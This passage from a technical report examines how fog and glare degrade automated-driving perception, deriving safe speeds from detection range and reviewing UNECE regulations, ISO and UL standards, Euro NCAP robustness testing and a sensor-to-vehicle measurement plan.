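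Without logs, the cause of a single crash can be uncertain as well. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure marked with cones and flares in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but when Digital Trends described the case, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part. First impressions can be wrong. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, found that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator. In a glare crash, the equivalent evidence would be the camera images, the detector's scores and the alert history, all timestamped by the same clock.

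Cases in which perception degrades without causing harm are the hardest to count. A driver who gets an alert, takes over and drives on through the fog has no reason to report it, and neither does a driver whose car slows down by itself. Suppose FSD's monitor failed nine times and each failure ended in a crash. The crash reports would be the same whether the monitor had also given timely alerts on 10 other drives or on 10,000, but its failure rate would be nearly half in the first case and less than one in 1,000 in the second. It would take logs of uneventful drives to tell the two apart. Those logs would also need an independent measure of visibility, because a drive with no alert may have been in clear conditions, or the monitor may have failed without a crash.

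## Design methods, standards and acceptance tests for degraded perception

A car can compensate for a shorter detection range by slowing down. It can stop for anything standing in its lane as long as its stopping distance is shorter than its reliable range, the distance at which it dependably detects a stationary object.

### Matching speed to detection range

With a reaction time t and a deceleration a, the stopping distance at speed v is vt + v²/2a. Setting this equal to the reliable range R and solving for v gives the highest safe speed,

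v = a·(√(t² + 2R/a) − t).

The table assumes a reaction time of one second. A deceleration of 5 m/s² represents firm braking on a good surface, and 3 m/s² represents braking on a slippery road. The last column is for a car that stays at 72 km/h until it detects the object, then brakes at 5 m/s².

| Reliable range | Safe speed, good surface | Safe speed, slippery road | Impact speed from 72 km/h |
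|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 97 km/h | 78 km/h | no impact |
| 60 m | 72 km/h | 58 km/h | no impact |
| 45 m | 60 km/h | 49 km/h | 44 km/h |
| 30 m | 47 km/h | 39 km/h | 62 km/h |
| 15 m | 30 km/h | 25 km/h | 72 km/h |

Halving the detection range from 60 to 30 metres lowers the safe speed by only about a third, from 72 to 47 km/h. Slowing down in time adds a few minutes to the journey, but a car still travelling at 72 km/h when it detects an object 30 metres ahead will hit it at 62 km/h.

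Whether the car can slow in time depends on how fast its range shrinks. If the range falls by r metres per second, the car has to decelerate at r/√(t² + 2R/a) to stay at the safe speed. With 60 metres of range and the good surface, the square root is 5 seconds, so gentle braking at 2 m/s² can keep up with a loss of 10 metres per second. With 30 metres of range, it can keep up with only about 7 metres per second. The car can therefore easily slow down in time when fog thickens over a minute, but glare that removes 30 metres of range in one second would require 6 to 8 m/s², which is close to emergency braking. Because the sun's position is predictable, a car with a map can work out that the road will turn towards a low sun and slow down before the bend, although it will sometimes slow needlessly because clouds are blocking the sun.

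"Reliable" also needs a numerical definition. In the earlier fog example, with a visibility of about 100 metres, the detector finds the car in half of all frames at 56 metres and in 99% at 40 metres. The first distance would allow a speed of 69 km/h and the second 56 km/h.

UNECE, the UN body that hosts vehicle rules used in many countries, applies the same reasoning to the approval of automated lane keeping systems in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). These systems drive on motorways without constant supervision but can ask the driver to take over. The regulation sets a minimum forward detection range for each top speed, from 46 metres at 60 km/h to 150 metres at 130 km/h, based on braking at 5 m/s².

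At 80 km/h the minimum detection range is 60 metres. Braking takes 49 metres, which leaves about half a second to detect the object, confirm it and apply the brakes. That may be enough in clear air, but a tracker takes longer to confirm a weak signal, so fog can lengthen the reaction time t as well as shorten the detection range R. Designers have to measure both in each condition.

### Degraded modes

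After a fault, a fail-safe design switches the function off and leaves the system in a harmless state, as when a faulty railway signal turns red. A fail-degraded design continues with reduced function, for example at a lower speed. A fail-operational design keeps the full function running, usually on duplicate parts.

A car on a motorway has no equivalent of the red signal, because somebody still has to steer and brake if the assistance switches off. Duplicate cameras help if one breaks, but not in fog, which affects both. A different type of sensor may keep the system working, provided the network has been trained to work without the missing one, as the experiments with removed sensors showed. For weather, a fail-degraded design is usually the realistic aim.

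In practice, the car restricts its operational design domain (ODD) while driving. UNECE's Regulation 157 distinguishes the top speed that the maker declares for optimum conditions from the "maximum operational speed", which the system selects for the current environment and state of its sensors. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed up to the maximum operational speed, and must lower that limit when its actual detection range or braking ability falls. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, a special interest group worked on this requirement while preparing the regulation for higher speeds.

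Restrictions can also apply to particular manoeuvres. Before changing lanes, a system under Regulation 157 must consider vehicles approaching from behind. If it detects none, it must assume that one is just at the limit of its actual rearward range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. If the car is travelling at 100 km/h where the limit is 130 km/h, the assumed vehicle closes at 60 km/h. The rules on how hard that vehicle may have to brake and how much room must remain then require a distance of about 81 metres. If rain cuts the rearward range to 60 metres, the car may not change lanes, even though it detects no vehicle behind.

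This rule avoids the error in the opening glare example, where the planner treated an empty list as an empty road. The speed formula avoids the same error for the road ahead, because it allows for a stationary object just beyond the reliable range.

A car can also switch modes too often. Suppose it restricts itself whenever its estimated range is below 60 metres, the true range is exactly 60, and the estimate varies randomly by about 5 metres from one second to the next. Half of the readings fall on each side of the threshold, so the mode changes about every two seconds. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, using different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode. The car could enter the restricted mode below 60 metres but leave it only after five readings in a row above 70. A single reading that high has a probability of about 2%, so five in a row would be very rare if the errors were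 independent. However, the car then stays slow for at least five seconds after the fog clears.

Mercedes-Benz says that Drive Pilot, its automated lane keeping system for motorways, has a wetness sensor in a wheel well and needs suitable weather. Waymo wrote in 2022 that its robotaxis estimate fog and rain with their own sensors. These are the companies' own claims, and a car that can measure fog doesn't necessarily choose a safe speed.

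### When stopping is dangerous

Under UNECE's Regulation 157, a system that cannot continue prompts the driver to take over and normally waits at least 10 seconds. If the driver does not respond, it performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to bring the car to its minimal risk condition, with hazard lights on and deceleration that should not exceed 4 m/s². In a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

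At 72 km/h, the car covers 200 metres during the 10-second wait and another 50 while stopping. If its reliable range has fallen to 30 metres, it drives most of that distance too fast to stop within that range. The regulation allows the system to slow down while it waits. Braking gently to 47 km/h at the start would cut the total distance from 250 metres to about 164, and after 3.5 seconds the car would be slow enough to stop within its range.

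Stopping can also cause a crash. Suppose the car stops in its lane in fog, and a driver approaching at 90 km/h sees it from 60 metres away. If the driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², they still hit the stopped car at 72 km/h. If the car were moving at 40 km/h instead, the same driver would slow to its speed with about 20 metres to spare. The car needs a reliable range of only 24 metres to drive at 40 km/h. While it has that range, continuing slowly to an exit or lay-by is probably safer than stopping in a traffic lane. The car does not have this option if saturation has removed the image completely and no other sensor can replace it.

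For this reason, where the car stops matters as much as the decision to stop. Regulation 157 requires the car to stop where the risk is reduced as much as the circumstances allow. A system may have a top speed above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. But changing lanes requires a sufficient view to the side and rear, so fog that forces the car to stop may also prevent it from leaving its lane.

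Bad weather can also affect a whole fleet at once. In April 2023 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that five Waymo cars had stopped in a residential street in dense fog and blocked traffic. This is mostly a nuisance on a quiet street, but several stopped cars on a fast road could be a serious hazard.

### How long drivers need to take over

Experiments on handing over control suggest that alerts in the last two or three seconds come too late for many drivers. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take over. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those reading. The slowest took more than 20 seconds in both conditions. There was no emergency, so some of that delay was a choice.

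Drivers respond faster when they have less warning, but not necessarily well. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those given five seconds decided sooner but generally reacted worse. Measuring takeover time only until the driver touches the wheel or brake can therefore make a short warning look better than it is.

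*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analysed 129 studies and found that drivers took over sooner after a sound or vibration than after a visual alert alone, and later if they were holding a device. This supports the concern about Tesla's silent yellow alert, although the analysis did not measure the effect of that change.

At 72 km/h, a driver who takes six seconds to respond covers 120 metres and then needs 40 more to brake, so an alert would have to come 160 metres before a stationary vehicle. If the car's reliable detection range is 60 metres, the system has to alert the driver when that range is shrinking, whether or not anything is in the way, because an alert triggered by detecting the vehicle would come too late.

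Even a prompt takeover may not be enough, because fog and glare also impair the driver's view. A driver who takes over at 72 km/h with 30 metres of visibility has the same difficulty stopping in time as the computer. The car should therefore slow down while alerting the driver, unless hard braking would endanger traffic behind, and it should keep responding to objects until the driver has control. With driver-assistance systems, the driver should already be watching the road and so ought to respond faster. A design that depends on this has to be tested with people who have used the system long enough to trust it.

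### What standards and approval rules require

ISO 21448 (2022), the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that occur even though no part is broken. In its terms, a camera that can't separate a shaded car from a bright sky has a performance limitation, and low sun is the triggering condition that makes it hazardous. Developers have to look for such combinations, improve the design or restrict its use, and then test both known and previously unknown cases. The standard does not set a detection range or a maximum slope for the degradation curve, and its tests of the warning depend on the hazards the developer identifies.

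UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It sets no pass mark for driving performance. A degradation curve and tests of the vehicle's response to poor visibility would both be good evidence, but their quality depends on the developer and on how hard the assessor questions them.

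Under UN Regulation 157, the approval authority or its test service checks that the system detects a motorcycle and a pedestrian at or beyond the declared range. It also tests whether the system avoids a collision when it meets a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. These track tests take place in conditions that allow the system to switch on. For conditions within the declared limits that the authority does not test, the manufacturer must show in an audit that the car remains under safe control.

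The regulation also requires strategies to detect and compensate for weather that shortens the detection range, for example by slowing down or handing control to the driver. Assessors examine these strategies, but the regulation does not prescribe a series of fog densities or glare levels for testing them. The public-road tests must cover different times of day and light levels and should include situations near the limits of the ODD, but a change in environmental conditions during the test is recommended, not required. Regulation 157 therefore tests whether a system passes under fixed conditions and regulates how it responds to worse ones, but does not measure how perception declines as conditions worsen.

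It is strictest about the request to take over, which must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration and escalate after four seconds at the latest. If the end of the ODD is known in advance, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. But it lists bad weather as an example of an unplanned event, for which the request is due when the system detects the event. A monitor that detects fog late can therefore comply with this rule and still leave too little time. A manufacturer could do better by treating a forecast fog bank or a predictable low sun as a planned event.

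UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The manufacturer must declare the system's boundaries, and the conditions to consider include fog, precipitation and light. When the system detects that it has crossed a boundary, it must immediately notify the driver and end its assistance in a controllable way. When it detects that it is approaching one, it must give "appropriate lead time", which the regulation does not specify in seconds. It must also avoid switching rapidly between active and stand-by modes, which requires something like hysteresis.

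Regulation 171 requires the manufacturer to document any boundaries that the system can't detect and justify why this does not make the system unsafe. The manufacturer must also describe what happens if the assistance stays on outside its boundaries. In this report's terms, these requirements address both silent failure and the gap between the ODD and the operating envelope. But manufacturers meet them mainly with documents for an audit, and the reliability of those documents depends on the measurements behind them.

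The track tests in Regulation 171 start with a base case, such as a stationary car on a straight road. Extended tests then vary the type of target, its position and the speed, and check that the system does not "unreasonably switch its control strategy". These tests could reveal an abrupt change in behaviour, but the prescribed variations don't include a series of fog or glare levels. Physical tests also include reaching a system boundary, although the authority may accept an audit or simulation for variations such as different boundary conditions.

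The number of runs is also small. A base test normally needs two successful runs, with one repeat allowed if either of the first two fails. A system that succeeds in 90% of runs would have a 97% chance of passing this part, but one that succeeds in only 70% would still have a 78% chance. The maker must provide other evidence that its system succeeds in at least 90% of the corresponding tests, and telling the two systems apart depends mostly on that evidence. A notice from the United Nations (2025) communicated amendments to the regulation, so approvals under later versions may have different requirements.

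For fully automated driving, the same UN forum adopted new global rules on 24 June 2026. A preparatory document listed by GlobalAutoRegs gives the new UN regulation the number 185. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a framework built on a safety case and a safety management system, which is the maker's organised process for finding and controlling risks. This approach can cover far more conditions than a fixed set of track tests, but it covers how steeply perception degrades only if the maker supplies the degradation curve or the assessor asks for it.

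The United States does not use these UN approvals, and carmakers certify their own cars. As issued in April 2024, NHTSA's rule on automatic emergency braking requires cars to avoid pedestrians in daylight and darkness at specified speeds, and to warn the driver of malfunctions, including those caused by a blocked sensor. Testing at these two light levels does not show how sharply performance changes between them.

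Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme, influences carmakers through its star ratings. Its braking protocols before 2026 called for dry weather and at least a kilometre of visibility, and prohibited driving towards or away from the sun in direct sunlight. These rules make results repeatable but exclude the situation in the opening example. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, explains that, to move beyond idealised conditions, the new programme varies more of each scenario and adds "robustness layers" that represent real-world uncertainty.

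Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) combines predictions of a car's performance with verification tests. A companion bulletin, *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), sets conditions for variables such as speed and initial position. This improves on testing one ideal case, since a system tuned to that case should lose points. But a car can be robust to a different starting position and still fail abruptly in fog. To measure how quickly performance declines as visibility worsens, the programme would need to test at several levels of visibility with everything else unchanged.

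The 2026 programme also assesses driver assistance in real-world driving. Euro NCAP connects this to complaints about annoying warnings and intrusive interventions, so the assessment may discourage carmakers from catching more failures by alerting drivers constantly. It is less suited to measuring missed warnings in rare weather, because an ordinary test drive is unlikely to encounter enough of that weather.

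### A measurement plan from sensor to vehicle

A designer can fill this gap by measuring the same conditions at every stage. The plan should begin with physical measurements, such as the extinction coefficient for fog, illuminance for darkness, and rainfall per hour. For glare, it should include the sun's angle from the camera's line of sight and how much light the windscreen scatters. The test objects should include difficult ones, such as a dark car and a pedestrian in dark clothing, with separate results for each.

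In bench tests, the designer increases each condition in steps and records the sensor's contrast signal-to-noise ratio, share of saturated pixels or echo strength. These measurements show the point at which the sensor's output no longer contains the information, so better software can't help. The steps should be smaller near saturation.

The next measurements use the complete perception system, with its real thresholds and tracker, as the vehicle approaches each object. For every approach, the designer records the distance at which the object enters the tracker's list and any later gaps in tracking. If the reliable range drops sharply between two levels of fog, another test halfway between them shows where the drop begins. To show with 95% confidence that a system detects an object by a given distance in at least 99% of approaches, a team needs 299 independent approaches without a miss. Most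 teams cannot run that many on a track for every combination of object and conditions, so they may have to use recordings and simulation for most combinations and check selected ones in real fog and sunlight.

The measured ranges then give a speed for each condition. The table below applies this method to the earlier simple fog model, taking the reliable range as the distance at which the detection rate in a single frame is 99%. It again assumes a one-second reaction time and braking at 5 m/s².

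| Extinction coefficient | Visibility | Reliable range | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per metre | 300 m | 120 m | 108 km/h |
| 0.02 per metre | 150 m | 60 m | 72 km/h |
| 0.03 per metre | 100 m | 40 m | 56 km/h |
| 0.06 per metre | 50 m | 20 m | 36 km/h |

A real system needs its own table, because the range depends on its sensors, network and objects. It also needs an estimate of current conditions, and overestimating the range is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the degradation monitor reports a range of 60 metres when the true value is 40, the car travels at 72 km/h and hits a stationary object at 51 km/h. The opposite error only makes the car slower than necessary. The designer should therefore report the excess speed that the monitor's errors cause, along with its detection and false-alarm rates.

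Closed-loop tests on a track come next, with both gradual and sudden changes in visibility. They should include an object that the car is already following and one that it has never detected. The designer compares the car's speed throughout each test with the safe speed for its measured range. The tests should also record the delays that NHTSA asked Tesla for, the number of mode changes, the impact speed of any collision, and where the car stops. Systems that rely on a driver should be tested with people who don't know when the alert will come, in a simulator if the track would be too dangerous. The team should set the pass criteria in advance, for example that the car never exceeds its safe speed for more than one second anywhere in its ODD.

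On public roads, every car should log its estimated range, speed, alerts and software version on every drive, and some cars should carry an independent visibility sensor to reveal missed degradation. The records required by UNECE's Regulation 157 are a useful minimum but too coarse. They list the reason for a takeover request only by category, such as an unplanned event, and the time only to within a second, in which a car at 72 km/h travels 20 metres. The designer must also repeat the relevant measurements after any update that changes the exposure, the network or a threshold, because any of these changes can shift the point at which detection drops.
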